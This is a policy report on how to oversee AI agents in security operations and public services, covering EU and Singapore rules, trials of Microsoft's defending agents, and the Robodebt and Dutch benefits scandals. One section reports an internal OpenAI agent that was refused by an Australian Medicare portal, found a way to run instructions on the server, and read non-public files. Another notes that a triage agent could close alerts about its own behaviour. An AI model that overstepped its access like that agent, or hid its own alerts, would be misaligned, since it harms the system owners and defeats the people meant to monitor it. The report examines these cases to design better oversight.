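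High-risk systems must record events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is short for some intrusions. In the Drift case, five to six months passed between the first intrusion and public news of the stolen data, so logs kept for only six months would barely have reached back to the first intrusion when the news came out.

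Whether these duties apply depends on the use:

| Use | High-risk under the Act? |
|---|---|
| Checking by face or typing that the clerk is who she claims to be | Not as biometric identification, because the Act excludes one-to-one verification |
| Identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces with a database | Yes, and in most cases two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it |
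| Monitoring and evaluating employees' performance and behaviour | Yes |
| Deciding who receives public benefits, or scoring a person's creditworthiness | Yes |
| Detecting financial fraud | Not as credit scoring, which has an exception for fraud detection |
| Acting as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure | Yes, but not if the component serves only cybersecurity |

The suspension agent is hard to classify under the Act. Its owner would describe it as a security tool, which suggests it is not on the high-risk list. But it studies when and where employees work, and if managers used its findings to judge employees, it would probably count as a high-risk system for monitoring workers. The Act exempts some listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not those that profile people. Before turning the agent on, the company should therefore decide what else it may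 use the findings for.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July, delays them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. From December 2027, a company that breaches the duties for a listed use could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

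The duties apply to most systems already on the market at the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. A significant change is harder to identify in an agent whose vendor replaces the underlying model every few months than in a fixed classifier, and providers have an incentive to call each replacement minor.

### The right to a human decision under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and protects the clerk in some situations. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person gives explicit consent. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side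 and contest the decision.

Being locked out for an hour probably isn't serious enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply, but losing a week's pay because of a suspension might be. Someone who finds all her work through an app loses that work when she loses her account. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber had used automated fraud detection, not an AI agent, and said that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic.

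An approval button doesn't necessarily take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. European data-protection authorities expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the outcome. The EU's Court of Justice went further in its 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency, holding that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, an agent's recommendation might count as the decision if analysts almost always follow it and the result is serious enough.

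Article 22 gives the clerk a remedy after the agent has acted, but it doesn't require the company to keep a list of agents or to limit `accounts:suspend` to one account. Other parts of the GDPR come closer to requiring such controls, because a company must process only the personal data it needs, protect it, and assess high-risk processing in advance. These duties could cover an agent that searches the clerk's mailbox for a travel booking when the leave calendar would be enough. But because they protect personal data, they barely apply to an agent that changes a firewall rule.

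### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore's IMDA wrote its 2026 framework specifically for agents. IMDA asks organisations to assess and limit risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and help users act responsibly. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain liable under existing law for what their agents do.

For a company setting up the suspension agent, IMDA's framework is more practical than the AI Act. It gives direct advice on designing permissions and approval requests, and it applies whether or not legislators have listed the agent's use. IMDA can revise the framework quickly as products change, while the EU needed a new law even to move the Act's deadlines.

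A voluntary framework is most likely to attract companies that already want to control their agents. Dayos shared its experience for publication, but a company that gives its agents shared administrator credentials has no reason to publicise that, and IMDA's framework has no penalty for the practice. If that company's agent wrongly suspended the clerk, she would have to find a breach of an actual law, such as employment or data-protection law, before anyone could hold the company accountable.

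## How is oversight designed for agents that defend computer networks?

Vendors of security software mostly recommend letting the software act alone when waiting is dangerous and the action is easy to undo, and requiring human approval for changes that could disrupt a whole organisation. Law and official guidance leave most of the details to each organisation, so its security team has to decide which actions need approval.

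### What a security operations team does

Many large organisations have a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches their networks for attacks. Its work starts with alerts from sign-in systems, email filters and endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors laptops and servers. First-line analysts sort the alerts, a step called triage. Investigators take the ones that look real and work out what the intruder has reached. Someone then isolates a laptop or suspends an account, and later changes a sign-in rule so the same attack fails next time.

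Vendors now sell agents for each of these steps, mainly because there are too many alerts. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) cites a four-year study in which analysts faced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which only 0.01%, or roughly 2 to 13, came from real attacks. ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* describes a survey by Dropzone AI, which sells agents for this work. Respondents said that teams never investigate 55% of their alerts. Agents make mistakes, but without them those alerts would not be investigated at all.

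Some companies have already handed first-line security monitoring to agents. At DXC Technology, an IT services company, agents now cover all of this work, its security chief says in TechTarget's *How DXC Technology uses agentic AI in the SOC*. DXC is retraining its first-line analysts as threat hunters and incident responders.

### What one product does without approval

Microsoft Defender, a widely used security suite, has a Security Alert Triage Agent that starts whenever a supported alert appears. According to Microsoft, the agent examines the evidence and decides whether the alert is real. It closes false alarms by itself, but if it finds an attack, it leaves the incident open for an analyst without suspending any users. It handles emails that employees report as suspicious. In preview, it also handles some cloud alerts and three kinds of identity alert, including one for an account taken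 over after an intruder tried common passwords on many accounts.

The agent needs permission only to read data and manage alerts. It can't lock anyone out, but if it wrongly closes the alert about the payroll clerk's account, a theft could go unnoticed. Microsoft tells customers to give the staff who monitor the agent at least the same permissions, which makes sense because they need to see the evidence it used. Only a Security Administrator can pause or remove the agent.

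Automatic attack disruption, a separate Defender feature that isn't an agent, does suspend accounts. Microsoft says it uses detectors, decision trees, neural networks and small language models to identify what an attacker controls, then applies built-in responses. The product therefore lets a set of classifiers disable accounts but gives little power over them to the agent with the most discretion.

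| Task | What the software does alone | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting alerts | Classifies each alert and closes false alarms | Investigate the alerts it marks as real |
| Containing an attack | Suspends accounts and isolates devices | Release them, and exempt chosen accounts or devices |
| Changing sign-in rules | Drafts a rule that has no effect yet | Start the rule and extend it to more staff |

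### The cost of waiting and the cost of a wrong response

An intruder can use any time a team spends on approval. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, estimates that AI attackers gain privileges and move between machines about 47 times as fast as human benchmarks. The estimate combines several organisations' research and appears on a promotional page, so it is only a rough guide. The security company Blackpoint claims that its agent contains hijacked accounts in less than two minutes on average (Help Net Security, *Blackpoint AI SOC Agent autonomously contains identity-based attacks*, 2026).

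Microsoft (2026) describes a ransomware attack in which Defender raised alerts on the first day, while the intruder was still exploring the network. By the second day, the intruder had credentials for several powerful accounts. Defender then automatically acted against five compromised accounts and blocked thousands of sign-in attempts. Microsoft chose this case to promote the feature, but it probably helped. A team that had followed up the first day's alerts might not have needed automatic action.

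The same feature can shut down a network. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports that Marcio Enriquez, a student at the SANS Institute, simulated an attack across a test network with 18 accounts. Defender disabled all 18, including the domain administrator's, which made the network's central directory inaccessible. Enriquez set out to provoke this result in a very small network, so the experiment doesn't show how often it happens. Microsoft declined to comment on his paper. It advises customers to leave the feature on, because even minutes of delay can let an attack do more damage, and to exempt particular users or devices where necessary.

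Enriquez also describes an incident from 2025 in which a correct automatic response still caused trouble. An employee entered her password on a fake website, and within minutes Defender disabled her account and restricted sign-ins on several devices. The analysts didn't realise that Defender had done this, so they mistook the restrictions for a spreading attack and called in the security leadership.

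A simple comparison shows when acting at once is better than waiting for a person. Let p be the chance that the alert is right, D the harm an intruder would do during the wait, and W the harm of acting against an innocent account. Acting at once is better if:

```
p × D > (1 − p) × W
```

Microsoft says it keeps the precision of its containment actions at 99% or higher. At 99%, acting at once is better unless W is more than 99 times D, and W would usually be below that limit when suspending an ordinary clerk's account. At 44%, the precision of the high-threshold detector in the earlier example, acting at once is better only if W is less than about 0.8 times D. D is smaller if an analyst can answer within a minute, so a well-staffed night shift weakens the case for automatic action.

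In Enriquez's test, the automatic responses disabled all the accounts together, so nobody could sign in to restore them. High precision would not have prevented this shutdown. Enriquez had simulated hostile activity across many accounts, so the detectors may have been right about most of them. A team therefore has to consider the combined effect of its automatic responses as well as the accuracy of each one.

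### Which actions need which oversight

The table below applies this reasoning to common responses. It assumes good evidence of an attack and a company that can do without one person for an hour. A hospital would need stricter rules for any device used in treatment.

| Action | Harm if wrong | Ease of reversal | Cost of delay | Suitable oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close an alert as false | A real attack continues unseen | Easy, if someone notices | Low for one alert, high for a large backlog | Automatic, with later review of a random sample |
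| Demand a fresh sign-in with stronger proof | Brief interruption | Immediate | High | Automatic |
| Isolate one workstation | One person stops working | Easy for an operator | High | Automatic under supervision, with a cap |
| Suspend one ordinary account | One person loses access to most systems | Easy, though missed work remains | High | Automatic on strong evidence, otherwise prior approval |
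| Suspend an administrator or isolate a key server | Many people stop working, and repair may be difficult | Hard if no other administrator has access | High | Prior approval, with a milder automatic step meanwhile |
| Apply a new sign-in rule to everyone | Mass lockout | Easy only if an administrator can still sign in | Usually low | Trial run, then prior approval at each stage |
| Delete an account or wipe a device | Permanent loss of data | Often impossible | Low once the account or device is contained | Prior approval |

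A milder step helps most when both waiting and acting are dangerous. In SC Media's *Stay ahead in the SOC*, Dan Brostron of Palo Alto Networks, another security vendor, recommends reducing a user's privileges or requiring stronger proof of identity while analysts investigate. If the payroll clerk really is at a conference, she can keep working by providing proof that a thief with only her password wouldn't have.

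Reversing an action can also take longer than the table suggests. Prinos and Brush could release isolated devices with a program, but a person had to release each contained user by hand in Microsoft's portal. Releasing 500 wrongly contained users at one minute each would take more than eight hours.

### How the agents perform in trials

Microsoft employees have run randomised trials of two agents that the company sells. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) recruited 167 outside security analysts to judge 25 emails each, drawn from 93 that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Of the 93, 11 were malicious. One group of analysts worked without the agent. Another saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it classified as malicious at the front of the queue. A third received the emails in the same order but didn't know that an agent had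 sorted them.

The agent had judged all 93 emails correctly, so Bono planted two errors in each queue by changing the verdict on one harmless email to "malicious" and on one malicious email to "harmless". This imitated an agent that finds 80% of malicious emails and is right 80% of the time when it calls an email malicious, which Bono says is close to what Microsoft measures internally.

The results below assume that analysts review only the emails the agent marks as malicious, as in the real product. Recall is the share of malicious emails found, and the F1 score combines recall and precision on a scale from 0 to 1.

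| | Without agent | With an error-free agent | With an 80% accurate agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails found per minute | 1 (baseline) | 6.5 times as many | 5.0 times as many |
| F1 score | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Recall | 79% | 88% | 70% |

The last column is closer to ordinary use than the error-free results that lead Bono's summary. It still shows a large gain in speed and fewer false alarms. The trial was too small to support Bono's conclusion that the agent does not reduce protection, which rests on the lack of a statistically significant fall in recall. The trial tested whether recall would stay within three percentage points of manual work, and after adjusting for experience, estimated recall was four points lower.

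Around four fifths of the gain in speed came from sparing analysts the emails that the agent judged harmless. When analysts did see those emails along with the agent's verdict, they missed 46% of the malicious ones, compared with 17% for analysts working without the agent. Bono concludes that there is little point in showing analysts these emails, since analysts mostly agree with the agent.

But analysts still catch 54% of the agent's mistakes when they see them. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, of which 120 are malicious, and the agent wrongly closes 24 of those. Analysts would catch about 13 of the 24 if they reviewed every closed email. At two minutes each, reviewing all 880 closed emails would take 29 hours, so Bono is probably right that few teams should do it. A team could instead review a random sample with the agent's verdicts hidden. Hiding the verdicts should help analysts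 catch more of the agent's mistakes in the sample, although analysts working without the agent also wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless emails.

The second trial tested the agent that proposes sign-in rules. Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, hired 162 freelance identity administrators and gave 79 of them the agent. The administrators worked in a simulated small organisation, where they merged overlapping rules, looked for missing ones, planned how to introduce a new rule gradually and added new users to existing rules. Those with the agent scored an average of 2.66 out of 4, 48% higher than the 1.80 average of those without it. They were also 43% faster at equal accuracy.

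On the hardest task, finding missing rules, the score rose from 0.15 to 0.46. An administrator who relied on the agent for this task would still make many mistakes. Bono and colleagues did not measure overreliance, so the trial doesn't show whether administrators would reject a bad suggestion, such as a rule that locks out the payroll office.

Outside tests are fewer and smaller. Prinos and Brush, whose employer sells automated penetration testing, built a framework for testing agents that choose Defender's settings. They used their employer's product to attack a network of eight machines. In early trials, Defender's automatic response suspended accounts and isolated machines before the attack had produced much data, partly because alerts from previous runs had raised the machines' risk level, so the researchers had to clear those alerts between runs. They also recommend tracing each blocked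 attack to the setting that blocked it, because otherwise the agent may get credit for a block that Defender made by itself. A company that judges its agent by the number of blocked attacks could also credit it wrongly.

### Safeguards for a defending agent

An emergency account, often called a break-glass account, is an administrator account that staff use only when normal access fails. Microsoft advises organisations to exempt these accounts from sign-in rules so that a badly written rule can't lock everyone out. However, it recommends against exempting any account from Defender's automatic attack disruption, because Defender will not suspend an exempt account, which makes that account valuable to an intruder.

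Enriquez's test suggests that exempting no accounts is also dangerous. A sensible compromise is to exempt one or two emergency accounts, store their credentials offline and alert several people whenever anyone uses them. Only a Global Administrator or Security Administrator can change Defender's list of exemptions, so the defending agent should hold neither role. With either role, it could remove an emergency account's exemption and then suspend the account.

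Administrators can test sign-in rules in report-only mode, and they can test other settings before enforcing them too. Prinos and Brush describe Microsoft's advice to run new endpoint settings in audit mode for 30 days, correct the false positives and only then let the settings block anything. A month of records can still miss rare events, such as work an accounts team does once a year.

Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent phased rollout* describes five stages for rolling out a sign-in rule after the trial run. The agent proposes applying the rule to small, low-risk groups first and larger ones later. An administrator starts the process and approves each new stage. If the rule blocks more than 10% of sign-ins during any stage, the rollout pauses automatically.

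This pause protects against widespread failures but not against one confined to a single department. Suppose a stage covers 1,000 employees who sign in equally often, and the new rule blocks all 40 people in the payroll office. Only 4% of sign-ins fail, so the rollout continues. The company could add a separate failure limit for each department, or phone someone in each department before moving to the next stage.

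A limit of five suspensions, like the gateway's, would have kept 13 of the 18 accounts in Enriquez's test active until a person approved more suspensions. It would have been just enough to suspend the five compromised accounts in Microsoft's ransomware case, but a sixth would have had to wait. When the software reaches its limit, it could therefore require stronger proof of identity from users of any other suspect accounts instead of doing nothing. The shared counter would have to include suspensions by automatic features as well as by agents. The software should also never suspend the last working administrator account, even below the limit.

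Someone also has to watch the agent itself. Will Ledesma of the security company N-able warns in *The SOC Is No Longer Human-First, And That Changes Everything* (2026) that an attacker who controls a defending AI system could issue harmful commands at machine speed. A triage agent could also close alerts about its own behaviour, which would be harder to notice. Organisations should send alerts about the agent's identity directly to people and keep them out of any queue the agent can edit. The monitoring tool also needs its own credentials, so that an intruder who takes over the agent can't switch it off.

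People need to recognise automatic actions, which the analysts in the 2025 incident did not. Defender now marks affected incidents with an "Attack Disruption" tag and a yellow banner. It also helps to check an agent's past decisions regularly. In PCQuest's *Agentic AI in cybersecurity*, Aaron Bugal of the security company Sophos says that reviewing an agent's completed investigations is especially important in the first 90 to 180 days.

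### Who may use the strongest models

AI developers exercise another kind of oversight by deciding who can use their models' most dangerous abilities. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had reached the "Critical" level for cyber risk under the company's own safety rules. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the version for general use can review code for security flaws and repair them. It refuses more advanced requests, such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that shows an attacker could use a flaw.

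At launch, only a small group of testers had full access. Fortune (2026) reports that the group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. OpenAI planned to widen access through Daybreak, its programme for approved defenders. Members must verify their identity, accept monitoring and restrictions on use, and sign legal statements, according to The Next Web. Since 1 September, individual members have also needed a hardware security key, which makes their accounts harder to steal.

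One reason to restrict access is that the same exploit can help a defender confirm a flaw or an attacker use it. The model can't reliably distinguish between them, but an identity check gives the provider someone to hold responsible and an account to close. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI argues that trusted defenders should get these abilities before attackers use them at scale. Vetting also limits how many people run models with weaker safeguards, which OpenAI warns carry extra risks from misuse and misaligned behaviour. Campus Technology adds that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor under some adversarial conditions, which is another reason to begin with a small group.

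Opponents argue that restrictions slow down the people who follow the rules. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models. The Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* contends that defenders need more advanced tools than attackers have, and points out that attackers can already use publicly available models. The Cato Institute generally opposes regulation, but the argument has force because OpenAI's identity checks do not apply to models that anyone can download. Vetting may also favour large organisations. A small hospital with two IT staff could need the tools as much as a national power company does, but have a weaker claim to a place among the first testers.

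Providers differ in how widely they offer their cybersecurity models. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* reports that OpenAI offered an earlier model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to thousands of verified defenders a week after Anthropic had limited its more powerful Mythos model to 11 organisations. Fortune reports that OpenAI regards sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue, which also gives it a commercial reason to widen access.

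A delay of several months could seriously hinder a team that looks for flaws in software. It would have very little effect on the suspension agent, which needs sign-in records and permission to suspend accounts but not exploits. For the same reason, a provider's restrictions on hacking would do little to protect the payroll clerk.

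## How is oversight designed in public services?

Public bodies mostly oversee automated decisions by testing a system before they use it and letting people appeal its decisions. In Australia and the Netherlands, appeals failed for years to stop two faulty systems, because a successful appeal corrected one case and left the method in use. Someone who lives on a benefit can't switch governments the way an employee might switch employers, and a wrong decision may leave her unable to pay her rent.

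### Where governments use these systems

| Task | Typical system | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Proving identity for a service | Classifier that compares a face with a document | Shuts out a genuine claimant |
| Matching records across agencies | Fixed rule that looks for conflicting entries | Confuses two people or two periods |
| Flagging suspected benefit fraud | Classifier that scores claims | Sends investigators to innocent people |
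| Helping citizens or caseworkers | Chatbot, or an agent if it can also act | Gives wrong advice or issues a wrong document |

Many AI assistants in public services only talk to users. GOV.UK Chat answers questions from official guidance, according to *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, an announcement by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). TechRadar's *UK Government department to use AI in benefits claims* reports that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has sought bids for a conversational AI agent, which would mainly route phone calls. Anthropic is helping DSIT build an assistant that will give jobseekers tailored advice.

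Ukraine opened Diia.AI, an agent on its government services portal Diia, to the public in September 2025. A user could type "I need an income certificate", and the agent would deliver one to her account. Since May 2026 it has also issued residency certificates for adults and children, and it notifies people of traffic fines with a link for paying them, according to *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026) by Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation. The ministry still described it as an open beta test.

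Fedorov, the minister responsible, describes the safeguards in *Diia.AI*. The agent uses Google's Gemini model in the cloud and a system inside Diia's secure perimeter. The cloud model doesn't receive data from state registries, and a filter blocks harmful or suspicious requests. Presumably the model identifies which certificate the user wants, and ordinary software inside the perimeter fills it in. This division is sensible because a misled model could then request the wrong document but couldn't invent someone's income. Neither announcement gives an error rate or explains how to contest a wrong certificate.

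RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* (2026) reports that by March 2026 more than 200,000 people had used the agent and received over 6,000 certificates. The stakes are fairly low because users request the document themselves and can see whether it is right. A child's residency certificate is more sensitive because it could reveal the child's address to a parent who has lost custody. Diia's own software, not the model, should check who is entitled to it.

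### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme that reclaimed welfare payments between 2015 and 2019. It applied a fixed rule to matched records and involved no AI agent.

Employers reported each person's annual pay to the tax office, and welfare recipients reported their earnings to the benefits agency every fortnight. When the two disagreed, the software spread the annual figure evenly across the year and treated the average as the person's actual income in each fortnight.

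Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income:

```
annual pay        = 13 × A$1,000 = A$13,000
average           = A$13,000 / 26 = A$500 a fortnight
apparent omission = A$500 in each of 13 fortnights on benefits
```

If her benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar she earned, the rule would bill her A$3,250 that she didn't owe. Every input is accurate, so the error comes from the inference. The rule works only for people with steady pay, but many people claim benefits because they have just lost a steady income.

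The agency then made recipients disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Some never saw the letter because it went to an old address. If a recipient didn't reply, the software used the average. Staff had checked about 20,000 mismatches a year by hand before the automated scheme, which reached about 20,000 a week.

From 2017, some people won their appeals because members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled that an average did not prove a debt. The department complied in those cases but kept using the method on everyone else. The tribunal's higher division published its decisions, but the department chose not to challenge the rulings there, so other recipients had little chance of hearing about them.

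The government conceded in a Federal Court case in November 2019 that averaging alone could not establish a debt. In 2021 the court estimated that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, of whom about 381,000 had paid A$751 million. The government refunded the money and paid A$112 million in a settlement, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. A Royal Commission found the scheme neither legal nor fair, according to The Canberra Times' *New Services Australia boss to face big test at estimates*. The head of Services Australia, which now runs the country's welfare payments, told the newspaper that the agency would test new ideas with the public early instead of perfecting them in private.

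### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefit system also operated without AI agents. The tax administration paid parents an advance towards childcare and checked their entitlement afterwards. From 2013, a classifier that learned from past cases scored applications for risk, and officials examined those with high scores. For part of the time it was in use, one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Separate fraud teams, staffed by people, suspected certain childcare agencies and stopped payments to the parents who used them.

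A high score only flagged a file for review, but the review had severe consequences. Parents had to prove every cost, and officials often didn't tell them which document was missing. If a parent could not show that she had paid a small part of the bill herself, the administration could reclaim the whole year's benefit, which sometimes came to tens of thousands of euros.

The courts had the power to stop this, but the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. In 2017, the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families and called for compensation, but most of them waited years for it. A parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. It offered each affected parent at least €30,000. By 2025, officials had recognised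 more than 40,000 parents as victims.

The Dutch tax administration also kept a blacklist of more than 270,000 suspected fraudsters. The country's data-protection authority fined it €3.7 million over the list in 2022, having already fined it €2.75 million for its use of nationality data. A family could win back its benefit and still face suspicion elsewhere because of a blacklist entry it didn't know about.

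Appeals failed to correct the two schemes for different reasons. Australia's tribunal applied the law correctly but could change only the case before it. The Dutch court could have changed the practice for everyone but declined to for years. In both countries, few people appeal. If a system issues 1,000 wrong debts, 5% of the recipients appeal and all of them win, 950 wrong debts remain. A manager who judged the system by the 50 successful appeals would badly underestimate the problem.

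### The US minimum practices

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, sets rules for how federal agencies use AI. Its 2025 memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, requires minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. An AI use is high-impact, with or without human review, if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety.

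OMB presumes that several uses discussed here are high-impact, including decisions on benefits, fraud detection in government services, and biometric checks that control online access to benefits. An agency must then:

- test the system before use, in a way that reflects real conditions
- write an impact assessment covering purpose, data quality, costs and effects on privacy and rights, which someone outside the development team reviews and a named official signs
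- monitor the system for harm after deployment
- train the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- offer affected people timely human review and an appeal, where appropriate
- collect feedback from users and the public

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices or stop using the AI. They may exempt small, short pilots. An agency's chief AI officer may also waive a practice that would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations, but must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

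These rules would have covered the Dutch classifier but probably not Robodebt. OMB's definition of AI excludes systems that follow only rules written by people, and Robodebt's income averaging was such a rule. An agency could therefore face stricter duties for a cautious classifier than for a crude formula used to bill hundreds of thousands of people.

The list also doesn't require agencies to tell people that AI affected their case or to keep paying a benefit during an appeal, two protections that Robodebt's recipients needed. Other laws may require either one. The memorandum itself creates no rights for the public, so a claimant can't sue an agency just for skipping a practice.

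The high-impact category was apparently still in use in late August 2026. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the Office of Personnel Management was then advising other agencies on which hiring tools probably fell outside a category that needs closer risk management.

### What agencies report about compliance

US agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses. According to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), the 2025 inventories list 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, up 105% in a year. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts the rise at nearly 70%, apparently because it starts from a higher count for 2024. Part of the increase comes from better reporting. NASA, for example, went from 18 entries to 425 but said its use had not changed much.

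Agencies labelled about 430 of the uses (12%) high-impact. They decided that another 110 were not high-impact, although OMB presumes that they are. Many justified this by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to determine whether AI is the principal basis when software informs a person, and that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision at all.

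Her objection matters a great deal for benefits, because an agency can call a caseworker's judgement the principal basis for a decision even if the caseworker approves nearly every recommendation.

FedScoop asked 28 agencies about the April deadline for AI risk management (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses and had withdrawn four others from deployment. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that monitoring and the independent review were unfinished. The State Department gave no information about appeals for either of its two high-impact uses. The Department of Energy relabelled two uses as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements.

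Five departments, including Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security, had neither replied nor posted an update. They may have complied without announcing it. Homeland Security officers use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and search for a biometric match, so outsiders have good reason to want the details.

Agencies write these entries themselves, and a completed "appeal process" field doesn't show that anyone has managed to appeal. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, examined OMB's guidance, not individual systems. It found that the guidance fully addressed two of ten privacy challenges and partly addressed the other eight (Collins, 2026, *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*). One gap was how to audit AI models that contain sensitive information, which an agency would need to know before letting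 an agent search claimants' files.

### When the agent belongs to someone else

All of these rules assume that the public body chose the system. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government server that had nothing to do with OpenAI. The agent was an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of public models, and it had been assigned to research medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

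The portal refused some of the agent's requests. According to OpenAI, the agent then found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

Most of the dates below come from emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out these documents. The dates are in Australian time; it was 18 June in the United States when the access took place.

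| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens non-public files | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff see the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
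| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |

At the hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian government websites.

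Most of the controls in the clerk's case would not have helped Services Australia. It had no token to revoke, no entry for the agent in its registry, and no analyst who could have refused the action. It could control only what its server accepted from anonymous visitors and what it logged. The portal was an old system, and the minister responsible has since asked for its data to move to a better-protected site. Logs matter even after a developer admits what its agent did, because without them Services Australia would have had to rely on OpenAI's account. It searched its logs to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI reported.

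The government is considering mandatory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome. A strict deadline could have removed most of the 29 days between OpenAI's record and its email, but not the 54 days before that, when OpenAI apparently hadn't noticed the incident. Noticing sooner requires someone to watch the agent as it runs. Kwon said OpenAI now does this during training tests, and KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that the company alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours.

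An outside attack can also harm claimants by shutting a service down. In November 2026, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions took systems offline after a cyberattack but continued to pay pensions and benefits (Pylas, 2026, *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*). The prime minister said AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, though investigators had not finished. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reports that the department promised not to penalise people who missed appointments because of the attack. The same principle, that claimants shouldn't suffer because the agency is uncertain, is a good starting point for designing an agent that checks claims.

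### A design for a mismatch in a benefit claim

Suppose a woman receives €900 a month in benefits and reported no earnings for March. The benefits agency's AI agent finds a tax record showing that she was paid €600 that month. Her benefit falls by 50 cents for each euro earned, so she may have received €300 too much. But the €600 may have been late pay for work in January that she had already declared, or the employer may have recorded another worker's pay under her number.

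| Stage | What the agent may do | What only a person may do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Compare records for the same month and the same person | Change the matching rule |
| Notice | Send a request for an explanation | Allege fraud |
| Evidence | Fetch the employer's entry for March | Demand bank statements |
| Decision | Set out the conflicting records | Decide whether she owes money, and how much |
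| Payment meanwhile | Nothing | Reduce future payments after a decision |
| Appeal | Send her the complete file | Decide the appeal, if not involved before |
| Correction | Notify every system that received the flag | Confirm that each one has changed its record |

The notice should name the employer, the month and the amount, and state that software found the difference, so that the recipient can answer the specific question without searching through all her old payslips. It should also give a phone number and the name of an office that can help. If she doesn't reply, the agent tries another address and then passes the case to a caseworker. A missing reply must never be treated as proof of a debt, because she may have moved house.

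The agency has to show that the claimant was overpaid, so the agent looks for the employer's payslip with the dates of the work, which would settle the matter. It has read access to her claim and to that one pay record, but no general access to her tax history. A prompt injection hidden in a letter she uploads could do little damage, because the agent can't decide the claim.

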